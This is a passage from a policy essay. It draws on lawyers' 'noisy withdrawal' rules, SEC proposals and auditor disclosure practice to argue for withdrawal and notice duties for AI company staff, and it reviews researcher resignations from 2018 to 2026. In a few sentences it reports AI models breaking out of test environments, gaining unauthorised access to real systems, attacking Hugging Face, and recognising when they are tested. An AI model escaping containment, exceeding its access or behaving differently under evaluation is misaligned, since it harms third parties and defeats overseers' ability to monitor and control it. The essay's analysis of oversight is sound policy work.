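One objection to a duty to resign is that it removes the most careful people, and a duty to withdraw could do the same. Someone who stays can read the next set of test results, warn colleagues and improve safeguards. A replacement hired to do work that someone else refused will probably worry less about it. The company may also avoid hiring anyone who seems likely to object.

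Suppose instead that five of the ten possible approvers would always refuse a certain kind of launch and the other five never would. If managers ask them one at a time in random order, refusals delay the launch by about four days on average. The next such launch faces the same average delay if the objectors stay, but no delay if they resign and the company hires more willing people.

The objection is much weaker against a duty to refuse the task. Staying is useful as a check only if managers think the person might sometimes refuse, because an employee who will approve anything to keep some influence gives them no reason to change their plans. OpenAI's staff kept their jobs and their influence only because their threat to leave was believable.

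Staying can also defeat its own purpose. Three of the Manhattan prosecutors assigned to the Adams case did not resign until April 2025. They wrote that one condition of returning to work was to express regret and admit that their office was wrong to refuse to dismiss the case, according to University of Wisconsin Law School's *Three more prosecutors resign in aftermath of dismissal of case* (2025). If they had accepted, the office would have kept three experienced prosecutors, but their colleagues would have learned that anyone who refuses will later have to apologize. Sullivan's choice is harder to judge. He may have saved colleagues' jobs by signing, and whether that was worth it depends on what they could still do in those jobs.

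A shared duty to withdraw would reduce the harm when a careful person leaves, because the replacement would have to refuse in the same circumstances. But a replacement who reads test results less closely, or is less inclined to suspect a problem, will find fewer reasons to refuse. The departure therefore does the most harm under a rule that relies on each employee's judgement of risk, and the least under a rule triggered by something like a missing test, which even a fairly incurious replacement can recognise.

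## Giving notice to outsiders

Suppose an employee reports a worrying test result, the directors read the objection and decide to launch anyway, and the employee leaves the project. Nobody outside the company knows that anything is wrong. The same problem arises when a lawyer quietly stops representing a client who is committing fraud. Koniak and colleagues point out that the client can carry on until the next lawyer discovers the fraud and leaves quietly too. But clients may stop trusting lawyers with their secrets if lawyers tell the victims everything. Noisy withdrawal is a compromise in which the lawyer leaves and lets outsiders know that something is wrong without telling them what it is.

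### A lawyer's letter to a bank

The ABA's early canons and its 1969 code once required lawyers to disclose a client's continuing fraud if the client had used their services to commit it. In 1974 the ABA exempted anything "privileged", and a year later it interpreted that word to cover all confidential information, which left almost nothing to disclose. Koniak and colleagues think the ABA was reacting to a lawsuit in which the SEC argued that securities law required this kind of disclosure. Only 14 of the more than 40 states with the old duty followed the ABA. In the 1983 Model Rules, the confidentiality rule, Rule 1.6, still had no exception for fraud, but a comment to it allowed lawyers to give notice that they had withdrawn and to disown documents they had written.

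The ABA's ethics committee addressed notice to outsiders in Formal Opinion 92-366, issued in 1992. Suppose a lawyer writes to a bank confirming that a client's contracts are valid, then discovers that the client forged them. The bank is still lending money because of the letter. Under the opinion, the lawyer must stop acting for the client and must withdraw the letter even if the client has already fired the lawyer, but can't mention the forgery. *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers after Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cramton, Cohen and Koniak, 2004) explains that the committee did not count withdrawing the letter as revealing a confidence, although doing so puts the bank "on notice that something is wrong".

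Critics objected that the bank could guess the rest. New York responded by adding an explicit exception to its confidentiality rule for information implied by withdrawing an opinion. A rule for AI staff should include a similar exception, so that employees don't have to rely on a court agreeing that a strong hint is not a disclosure.

Comments to two other rules suggest that lawyers sometimes have to alert outsiders. According to the comment to Rule 1.2, on helping with a client's crime or fraud, a lawyer who withdraws may also need to give notice of the withdrawal and disown documents. The comment to Rule 4.1, on honesty towards people other than the client, says that other law may in extreme cases require a lawyer to disclose client information to avoid assisting a crime.

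Outsiders learn more when a professional disowns a document than when the professional only leaves. A bank that hears only that a borrower's lawyer has left may assume that the borrower didn't pay the lawyer's fees. If the lawyer also withdraws a letter written to support a loan, the bank knows which loan to check.

### When a lawyer may give the reasons

Lawyers can also disclose confidential facts outright in some cases. The ABA added the exceptions for financial crime and fraud to Rule 1.6(b) in August 2003, by 218 votes to 201. At the same time it added Rule 1.13(c), for lawyers whose clients are organisations. Part 205 has its own exception for disclosure to the SEC.

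| Provision | What must be at stake | What the lawyer may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1.6(b)(1) | Reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm | What is necessary to prevent it |
| Rule 1.6(b)(2) and (3) | Substantial financial injury from a crime or fraud for which the client used the lawyer's services | What is necessary to prevent or repair the injury |
| Rule 1.13(c) | A clear violation of law that the organisation's highest authority fails to address, and that is reasonably certain to injure the organisation substantially | What is necessary to prevent the injury to the organisation |
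| Part 205 | A material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury, or a past one that made use of the lawyer's services | What is necessary to prevent or repair it, to the SEC only |

All these provisions allow disclosure without requiring it. Cramton and colleagues expected few lawyers, if any, to use the Part 205 provision. They thought lawyers who were free to disclose almost always chose not to, even when they could be sued for staying silent.

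The exception for death or bodily harm comes closest to what AI staff would need, because it doesn't depend on a crime or on injury to the company. But a test result rarely makes anyone's death "reasonably certain", so an AI rule that copied this wording would seldom apply before a launch. A short notice reveals much less than a full disclosure, so a rule could reasonably allow it with less certainty.

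### The SEC's two proposals

The SEC had already suggested in 1992 that a company's own lawyer might have to report misconduct to outsiders. Its report concerned the chief legal officer of the securities firm Salomon, who told the chief executive about a trader's crime and did nothing more when the chief executive failed to act. The SEC concluded that a legal officer in that position must take further steps, which could include telling the board, resigning or informing regulators.

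Its proposal of November 2002 was more precise. It applied to lawyers who had reported evidence of a violation inside the company and had not received an appropriate response within a reasonable time. They also had to reasonably believe that a material violation was continuing or about to happen, and that it was likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. A lawyer from an outside firm would then have had to:

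1. withdraw immediately, telling the company that the reason was "professional considerations";
2. notify the SEC in writing within one business day, giving the same reason;
3. promptly disown any document filed with the SEC that the lawyer had helped prepare and reasonably believed was, or might be, materially false or misleading.

The draft would not have required in-house lawyers to resign. It would have given them one business day to tell the SEC that they intended to disown a false document they had worked on, and required them to do so promptly afterwards. This seems to leave a gap, since an in-house lawyer who had worked on none of the false documents would have had nothing to disown. Koniak and colleagues noticed another problem, that the draft did not clearly stop in-house lawyers from working further on the matter they had reported.

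The chief legal officer would have had to tell any replacement that the previous lawyer had left because of professional considerations. If the violation was over, these steps would have been optional for lawyers.

The alternative proposed in January 2003 would have made the company responsible for telling outsiders. An outside lawyer would still have had to withdraw, but would have given written notice only to the company. An in-house lawyer would have had to stop work on the matter and tell the company in writing that its response was inadequate. The company would then have had two business days to report the notice and the circumstances behind it in a public filing. If it didn't, the lawyer could have told the SEC.

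The SEC also narrowed the trigger by requiring a lawyer to find "substantial evidence" of a violation, and it dropped the duty to disown documents. It expected notices to be rare under either version and estimated about ten disclosures a year among the roughly 18,200 companies the rule would have covered. Both proposals were still pending in 2004, and the SEC never adopted either.

### Three objections from the bar

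Most of the opposition came from lawyers, while Public Citizen (2003), a consumer group, supported the original proposal. The most common objection was that clients would stop confiding in their lawyers. Skadden (2003), a large law firm, predicted that companies would ask for less advice, hold back information, and break the law more often as a result. It thought the alternative version was no better, because it would only shift the whistleblowing from the lawyer to the company. Other commenters expected managers to keep lawyers out of meetings.

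Cramton and colleagues replied that confidentiality already had large exceptions. Lawyers could reveal secrets to defend themselves or collect a fee, and companies kept consulting them because they couldn't do business without legal advice. New Jersey required lawyers to disclose some client frauds and the District of Columbia prohibited it, yet nobody had shown that companies told their New Jersey lawyers less. The professors conceded that there was too little solid evidence for a firm conclusion either way.

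The objection is weaker for AI staff. A lawyer depends on what the client chooses to disclose, but the engineers who test a model produce the evidence themselves, so the company can't keep it from them. The company could still show results to fewer people or run fewer tests, which is another reason to give staff a right of access and to rely on a framework that commits the company to particular tests.

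The second objection was that lawyers would leave too early. Moser and Keller (2004), two lawyers active in the ABA, argued in *Sarbanes-Oxley 307* that the rule would drive lawyers away when a company most needed advice about a difficult problem. Other lawyers might avoid asking hard questions. Skadden thought a lawyer who feared a career-ending SEC case would withdraw before the company had time to respond.

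The professors' evidence suggested the opposite, since lawyers in fraud cases had usually stayed too long. But it came from a system that almost never punished lawyers for staying, so it is weak evidence of how they would behave under a strict duty. Cramton and colleagues also thought a duty would help lawyers persuade clients, because lawyers could blame the rule and, like Davis's engineers, expect it to bind any replacement.

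The third objection was that a notice makes a company look guilty without proving anything. It could set off an investigation and a shareholder lawsuit even if the lawyer was wrong. Moser and Keller imagine a company that expects to lose a major customer. Its lawyer thinks it must tell investors, but its independent directors think they can keep or replace the customer, and that announcing the loss now would do irreparable harm. Under the SEC's proposals, the directors might feel forced to announce it just to stop the lawyer from leaving. Moser and Keller thought this would shift decisions from directors to lawyers.

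Koniak and colleagues answered that a board could avoid a noisy withdrawal by obeying the law. That works as a reply to a board that is committing fraud, but it doesn't help one that has done nothing wrong. Skadden suggested letting independent directors, advised by a lawyer with no part in the matter, decide whether the notice was unreasonable. If they found that it was, the company would not have to report it, and the lawyer who gave it could not tell the SEC. This would protect innocent companies but also let the board silence the lawyer who was complaining about its decision. A fairer rule would let the directors publish a reply alongside the notice.

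### Spiegel's missing annual report

The collapse of Spiegel, an American retailer that owned the clothing chain Eddie Bauer, shows what can happen when lawyers report a violation to the top of a company and then stay on. A court appointed Stephen Crimmins to examine the company, and his report appears in Spiegel's *Form 8-K* (2003), a filing with the SEC.

Spiegel lost $587 million in 2001. Its auditor, KPMG, intended to warn in the annual report that the company might not survive. By mid-May 2002 the report was late, and Spiegel's outside law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, had plainly advised that withholding it was illegal. On 31 May, directors meeting in Hamburg decided to withhold it anyway. They feared that suppliers would read the warning and stop giving Spiegel credit.

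Kirkland kept working for Spiegel. In August and November the firm prepared notices telling the SEC that Spiegel could not file its quarterly reports because it was renegotiating its loans. Crimmins found that the firm knew Spiegel was really withholding the reports to hide the auditor's warning and other bad news. A Kirkland partner said that Spiegel had disclosed the underlying facts and that no rule makes lawyers resign when a client rejects their advice. Cramton and colleagues agree that lawyers need not resign over a client's lawful choices, but reply that they must when the client uses their services to break the law.

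The SEC sued Spiegel for fraud on 7 March 2003, and the company filed for bankruptcy ten days later. Crimmins concluded that a noisy withdrawal rule would have alerted the SEC sooner and given investors information they could have acted on. A notice sent just after the Hamburg meeting would have reached the SEC about nine months before it sued.

It is less clear how much the notice would have added. The SEC already knew that the reports were missing. Nasdaq had delisted Spiegel on 3 June 2002, and the Chicago Tribune had reported that the auditor would have to issue its warning if the company filed. But the SEC and investors had no clear sign that Spiegel's official explanation was false. Kirkland could have given them one by disowning the notices it had prepared.

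The threat of a notice might have been enough to get the report filed. Michael Otto, whose family held all of Spiegel's voting shares, told Crimmins that he would have ordered it filed immediately if anyone had told him that withholding it could be fraud. That was a convenient claim to make afterwards, but the directors had also considered replacing Kirkland that summer and decided against it because a new firm would have cost too much. A threat by Kirkland to leave would therefore have had some influence.

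In December 2003, the law firm Akin Gump stopped representing TV Azteca, a Mexican broadcaster. One of the firm's partners wrote to the broadcaster's directors that it was withdrawing because company officials refused to disclose enough about a deal. The deal could have earned the chairman $100 million. In the letter, the firm reserved the right to tell the SEC about the withdrawal and the reasons for it. No rule required the firm to notify anyone outside the company, but investors could learn of the dispute from a New York Times report on 24 December, which Cramton and colleagues cite.

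### Wording a notice for AI staff

When a lawyer withdraws for "professional considerations", outsiders have some idea what that means because lawyers have published rules about when to withdraw. If an AI employee left for "safety considerations", outsiders could not tell whether the problem was a skipped test, a military contract or a general fear of extinction. The employee's notice therefore has to give the specific reason. If the reason is a breach of the company's safety framework, the employee can cite the commitment that the company seems to have broken. Citing it reveals no trade secret, because the company has already published it.

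The notice should leave out test scores, launch dates, details of how the model works and anything that would help someone misuse it. A sentence explaining which questions get past a safety filter would be useful mainly to attackers. Naming a missing test can also be risky. If the company has released a model without testing whether it helps with biological weapons, a public notice that names the test would show attackers which model to try. The employee could cite the general promise to finish testing before release and leave the details in the internal report.

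AI staff could also disown documents. An engineer may have signed a test summary that the company shows to customers, or written part of the safety report it publishes with a model. Like the SEC's proposal, the rule should cover only documents that the person helped prepare. A notice might read:

> I have stopped work on a model that [company] plans to deploy, because I believe deploying it would break the company's published commitment to complete safety testing first. I reported this to the company on 3 March (report no. 17), and its directors decided to proceed. Please do not rely on the test summary I signed on 20 February.

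The words "I believe" allow for the employee being wrong, and the report number lets an authorised reader ask for the evidence. Someone who had signed nothing would leave out the last sentence. The notice still reveals that the company has a model close to deployment, which competitors might like to know, but this seems a minor drawback. The rule should state that sending the notice does not break any duty of confidentiality or any promise not to criticise the company.

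Nearly all AI staff are employees, so the in-house version of the SEC's alternative, which does not require resignation, suits them better than the rule for outside firms.

### Who would have to read it

Under the SEC's proposals, notice would have gone to the SEC, an obvious recipient because it can demand documents and take companies to court. Formal Opinion 92-366 suggests another recipient, the person relying on the document. For a test summary, this might be a hospital or bank about to connect the model to its systems. But many of the people a dangerous model could harm have no contract with the company. If the company uses the model only internally, there may be no customer to warn.

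A public notice would reach everyone, including attackers and competitors, but most readers could not judge it without the internal report. The best first recipient would be a government body with technical staff, secure ways to handle dangerous information and the power to demand the report. It could warn customers after checking the facts.

No outside body has a general duty to read notices from AI staff. California's SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but requires the office to review only reports from developers. An employee's objection to a planned launch would also often not count as such an incident.

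Giving notice to an outsider is not enough if the outsider does nothing, as happened with David Lochridge's complaint about OceanGate. Koniak and colleagues' argument that a board would rather obey the law than face a noisy withdrawal also depends on someone acting on the notice. If nobody does, the employee has risked a career and the company has little reason to change its plans.

The rule should therefore give the recipient duties too. It could require the recipient to acknowledge the notice within two business days, obtain the internal report and decide within ten days whether to investigate. The recipient could also publish how many notices it received each year and what it did about them. The work should be manageable if the trigger is narrow, given how few disclosures the SEC expected. A trigger that covered every employee's fears about AI could produce far more notices than anyone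 would read carefully.

Until such a body exists, the SEC's January 2003 alternative offers a partial substitute. The company would have to disclose that an employee had given notice, along with the employee's wording and any reply from the directors. If it failed to do so within two business days, the employee could publish the notice. Customers, journalists and investors could then react without waiting for a regulator. A company could adopt this arrangement voluntarily by adding it to its safety framework, but it could also remove it later.

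## What public exits have changed

American public companies already have to announce some departures, although the SEC never adopted its proposal for lawyers. They do so on Form 8-K, a report normally due within four business days of a major event. Item 4.01 covers changes of auditor, and Item 5.02 covers departures of directors and certain senior executives. No such rule covers AI researchers, so outsiders learn of their exits mostly from the people who chose to publicise them.

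### When a company must explain a departure

A company that loses its auditor must state whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it. The company must also disclose any serious disagreement with the auditor in roughly the past two years about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, even if they settled it. It must disclose certain warnings too, such as the auditor saying it could no longer rely on what managers told it. The company writes this account, but must show it to the former auditor and ask for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees. It then files the letter publicly with the SEC.

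Directors have a similar right of reply. If a director resigns, or refuses to stand for re-election, because of a dispute over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must file a description of the dispute. The director gets a copy and can answer in a letter, which the company must also file. But the duty applies only if an executive knows about the dispute. When a director leaves without complaining, the company only has to announce the departure and its date.

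The right of reply would be worth copying for AI staff. A company that gives the only account of a departure can present a protest as a career change, while readers who see only the employee's account can't tell what the company disputes. But the current rules would not help much, because Item 5.02 covers only directors and a few top executives. A frontier AI company with publicly traded shares would have to announce the departure of its finance chief, but not of its head of dangerous-capability testing.

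*Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) examines unexpected departures from American companies by independent directors, who are not part of management. Afterwards, the companies had worse share returns and operating results, and were more likely to correct their past accounts and face shareholder lawsuits. Share prices tended to fall when the departures became public.

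The directors' absence might have caused these problems, or the directors might have seen them coming and left. To distinguish these explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at directors' deaths. A death removes someone from the board just as a resignation does, but it doesn't depend on whether the director expects an accounting scandal. If losing a director harmed companies, similar trouble should follow deaths. The results fitted better with directors leaving because they expected trouble.

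Auditors seem to behave similarly. Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, found that auditors were more likely to resign when a client's legal risks had grown, and that investors reacted badly to the resignations. An auditor who leaves to avoid a lawsuit is responding to an existing problem. The exit warns investors, but neither study shows that leaving made anyone fix the problem.

A resignation is stronger evidence of a problem when people rarely resign from sound companies. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 10,000 companies are hiding something serious, and that auditors resign from 20 per cent of those (100 resignations) and from 1 per cent of the other 9,500 (95 resignations). Just over half of the resignations would then be from companies that are hiding something. If auditors instead resigned from 10 per cent of the sound companies, fewer than one in ten would be. The same applies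 to protest resignations from AI companies: if people resigned over every new model, outsiders would learn little about any particular model from a resignation.

### AI exits since 2018

The protest with the clearest result was over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to help analyse drone footage. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to drop the contract, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen were resigning. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

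That protest meets the test for an effective check because Google changed its plans. It did much less to stop the military from using AI. Other suppliers carried on the work, and the software company Palantir now provides the Maven system. Google later reversed itself, dropping its promise on weapons in 2025 and signing its classified contract in 2026 despite another staff letter.

| Date | Who left | Stated reason | Specific deployment named? | What followed |
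|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About a dozen Google employees, with about 4,000 signing a letter | Military use of AI | Yes, Project Maven | Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Safety had come second to products | No | OpenAI set up a safety committee that month, amid other disputes |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Several world crises, and pressure to set aside values | No | No known change |
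| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Advertising | Yes, adverts in ChatGPT | No known change |
| 2026, after the April deal | Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | Military use of AI | Yes, Google's Pentagon contract | No known change to the contract |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | A reckless race to superintelligence | No | Support from politicians and an invitation to testify |
| October 2026 | Sofia Liguori, Google DeepMind | Military use of AI | Yes, military contracts | No known change |

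Leike co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. When he left, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in late May 2024, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Leike's resignation may have contributed, but its effect is hard to isolate because many other things went wrong for OpenAI that month. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had also left, and the company was dropping the non-disparagement terms from its exit agreements after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had risked his equity by refusing to sign one, made this public.

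Sharma and Hitzig resigned in the same week of February 2026. Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter in which he wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had constantly felt pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not identify a particular decision for Anthropic to reconsider.

In an essay in the New York Times, Hitzig objected to OpenAI putting adverts in ChatGPT, to which users had entrusted an "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the adverts and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig feared that the money would create strong incentives to break those promises. Nobody could confirm this prediction from a test report or log, but outsiders learned from it which promises to watch.

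Tech Brew's *One exit after another* grouped both resignations with the departures of two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The co-founders' farewells sounded friendly, and Musk implied he had pushed them out. A count of that week's departures would therefore include at least two people who gave no safety reason. Tech Brew also doubted that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" before disappearing would slow anything down.

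The same article reports that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January after she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and questioned its safeguards against child exploitation. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, so outsiders can't easily interpret the dismissal. Under a rule like Item 4.01, OpenAI would have had to disclose the earlier disagreement and let her respond. The disclosure would not prove why OpenAI fired her, but it would give readers both accounts of the dispute.

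### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

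*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon criticised his two employers for different reasons. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible. He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

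Coxon urged other researchers to consider using "this moment to call for different conditions", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. He did not ask Anthropic to cancel a particular release. He also argued that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*.

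The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He added that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor. His account makes his resignation a poor example of a duty to withdraw, because he had no breach of the law or of Anthropic's safety framework to report, and his fear applied to the whole industry.

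Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore did not stand to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios published the interview. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Leike's resignation post had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's about a million in two days. Both men were better known in the field than Coxon, and so was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about similar dangers.

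Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more ready to listen. Polls show that opinion turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed having one nearby. People who worry about their electricity bills may be quicker to share bad news about AI companies, even if they don't worry about extinction. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep seeing it. A cascade can spread true or false claims, so the number of views doesn't make Coxon's warning more credible than Sharma's.

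The events of the summer probably mattered too. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models. After that, a warning about losing control of AI was much easier to believe than it had been in 2023.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

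Current Anthropic employees publicly supported much of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably act as people intend) and was not clearly on track to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He said that researchers could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

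These replies are much stronger evidence than Coxon's post alone. Hubinger and Marks have senior positions and more to lose by embarrassing their employer, and readers could no longer dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled newcomer. But the replies mostly confirmed what people at the company believe, not that Anthropic had broken a rule or was about to release a dangerous model. The belief wasn't new. Nolan points to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

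The replies also show that someone can signal without leaving. Hubinger told the public at least as much about Anthropic's lack of a plan as Coxon did, and he could continue working on one. But he was answering a post that already had a huge audience, and might have drawn much less attention without it.

Neither company responded immediately to reporters. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published a blog post asking Congress to regulate AI safety before it adjourned. He gave the reason as "a new chapter in AI capabilities" and cited OpenAI's own models and research. The company also emailed congressional offices that day, urging them to act. The timing suggests that OpenAI saw an opportunity or wanted to get ahead of criticism, but calling for legislation did not commit it to changing any planned release, and it had begun training a more powerful model on 28 August.

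### What Washington was already doing

Politicians reacted quickly. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, backed Coxon and promised a bill to ban superintelligence. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his demand that federal law require a way to shut AI systems down.

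Coxon's resignation may not have prompted the Senate bill that looked like the most important result of public exits. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, might introduce the bill the following week. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that the resignation had largely motivated the bill. But LaCasse relied on Gold, who wrote only that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers and described the bill as already in the works.

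The earlier record shows that Coxon could not have started it. On 30 July Klobuchar announced that she and Thune would advance an AI bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Disagreements with Anthropic at one point put a deal between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar on hold (Newsquawk, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*). Anthropic objected, among other things, to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power.

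Coxon's resignation may have given the senators a reason to hurry, but it wasn't enough to produce a law. In mid-September they were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the November elections as "essentially shut". By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the elections (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

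That day President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. The accord came three weeks after Coxon's post, but the White House had already shared details of a voluntary framework with several companies in August. The hacks also gave both sides an obvious reason to want an agreement.

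In early December Congress had stronger proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If one passes, that won't by itself show that Coxon's resignation led to it. One of the three revises the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which has a draft dated 22 July, nearly seven weeks before he resigned.

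Coxon had a more direct effect in New York. The speaker of the City Council, Julie Menin, asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, and he confirmed he would. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Turner and Kokotajlo were also due to appear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that the council could subpoena them. Anthropic chose Logan Graham, whose team tests its models for dangerous abilities.

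A hearing like this puts a critic's claims in front of people who can question the company. One of the council's proposals would require outside validation, a form of sign-off, before anyone could deploy some AI systems in the city. A city has far less power over a frontier company than Congress does, and the council was already considering these bills. Still, Coxon was invited because he had spoken out, so the invitation is the consequence that most clearly depended on his resignation.

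### The letter from people who stayed

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter without resigning. They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. Pachocki warned again the day before Coxon resigned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI.

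The letter had most of the advantages that Coxon's post lacked at first. It came from many people at several companies, and some were senior enough to know their employers' plans. It also addressed the companies' fear of competitors, because the government could set a pace that bound them all. This resembles Davis's argument that engineers can resist pressure when they expect others to do the same.

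It may also have affected what the companies did. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, partly in response to the concerns behind the letter. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), from the Associated Press, describes narrower pauses, with both companies stopping some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. Even a short pause to fix safeguards would count as an effective check. But a company whose model has just attacked another business has good reason to pause even without a letter from its staff.

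The July letter put much less pressure on anyone than the one OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023, because its signatories did not threaten to leave. They also addressed their request to a government that mostly wanted to speed AI up, and they did not specify which model to delay or for how long. The letter was much safer to sign, which probably helps explain why so many people, including executives, signed it.

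Staff at several companies could instead sign a commitment to refuse work on any model whose developer skipped a promised test. This would require much more courage than supporting slower AI development in general, but a company could end the dispute by running the test.

### Which exits had an effect

A specific demand helps because someone can grant it. Google could let the Maven contract lapse, and OpenAI could delete a clause from its exit agreements, but nobody at Anthropic could have met Coxon's concerns by changing one decision. A specific demand is not enough, though. Hitzig objected specifically to the adverts and Turner to the Pentagon contract, and neither is known to have changed anything.

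How much a company loses by giving in seems to matter at least as much. OpenAI lost very little by dropping an embarrassing clause. Giving up adverts would mean losing revenue, and Google had reason to fear what the Pentagon would do if it refused the 2026 deal. A protest is also more likely to work before the company has committed itself. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to a contract before the company had to decide whether to renew it.

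Personal sacrifice makes a warning more believable. Someone who gives up shares is unlikely to be inventing a danger to promote the company, which is how sceptics often interpret alarming statements from AI firms. But the sacrifice doesn't make the person right about the danger, and it is a wasteful way to prove sincerity. A rule requiring employees to submit their evidence to a competent authority would give outsiders a better basis for judging a warning than how much the employee had lost.

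Seniority did not determine how far a warning spread, since Coxon reached more people than Hinton, Leike or Sharma. Seniority mattered more when Hubinger and Marks backed him, because their jobs gave them a reason to know whether he was right. Recipients need to hear from someone close to the evidence, possibly a junior engineer who ran the test. An auditor's letter similarly carries weight because the auditor has seen the accounts.

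The most unusual thing about Coxon's case was that his colleagues corroborated his account publicly, but this depended on their willingness to post on X. A formal withdrawal rule could supply corroboration more reliably, because the recipient of a notice could ask the rest of the testing team whether it was accurate.

The effect of the recipient's power is harder to judge from these cases, because almost none of the exits reached a body that could stop a deployment. Coxon's post reached members of Congress, but a legislature takes months to act and has no procedure for investigating one researcher's fears. Google's leaders had complete power over the Maven contract and used it, but they had the same power in 2026 and signed anyway. A powerful recipient therefore also needs some independence from the people who want the deployment, as the SEC has from the companies it regulates.

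All these judgements rest on very few cases, all of which became public. An engineer whose quiet resignation persuaded a director to delay a launch would not appear in the table. Companies also rarely admit that a protest changed their minds, so some exits marked "no known change" may have had an effect. A compulsory notice with a right of reply would produce a better record, because the record would include departures nobody had a reason to publicise.

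## Protecting those who refuse and enforcing the duty

A rule requiring employees to refuse unsafe launches leaves them to bear all the consequences of refusing unless something stops the company from retaliating. The rule is only advice if nobody can punish those who ignore it, and reading advice made no difference to the developers in McNamara's experiment. Staff of frontier AI companies have some legal protection when they report a danger and less when they refuse to take part. If they do neither, no professional body can discipline them.

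### How OpenAI kept former staff quiet

In May 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms or lose shares they had already earned. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the terms would have barred former staff from criticising the company indefinitely, even if they relied on public facts.

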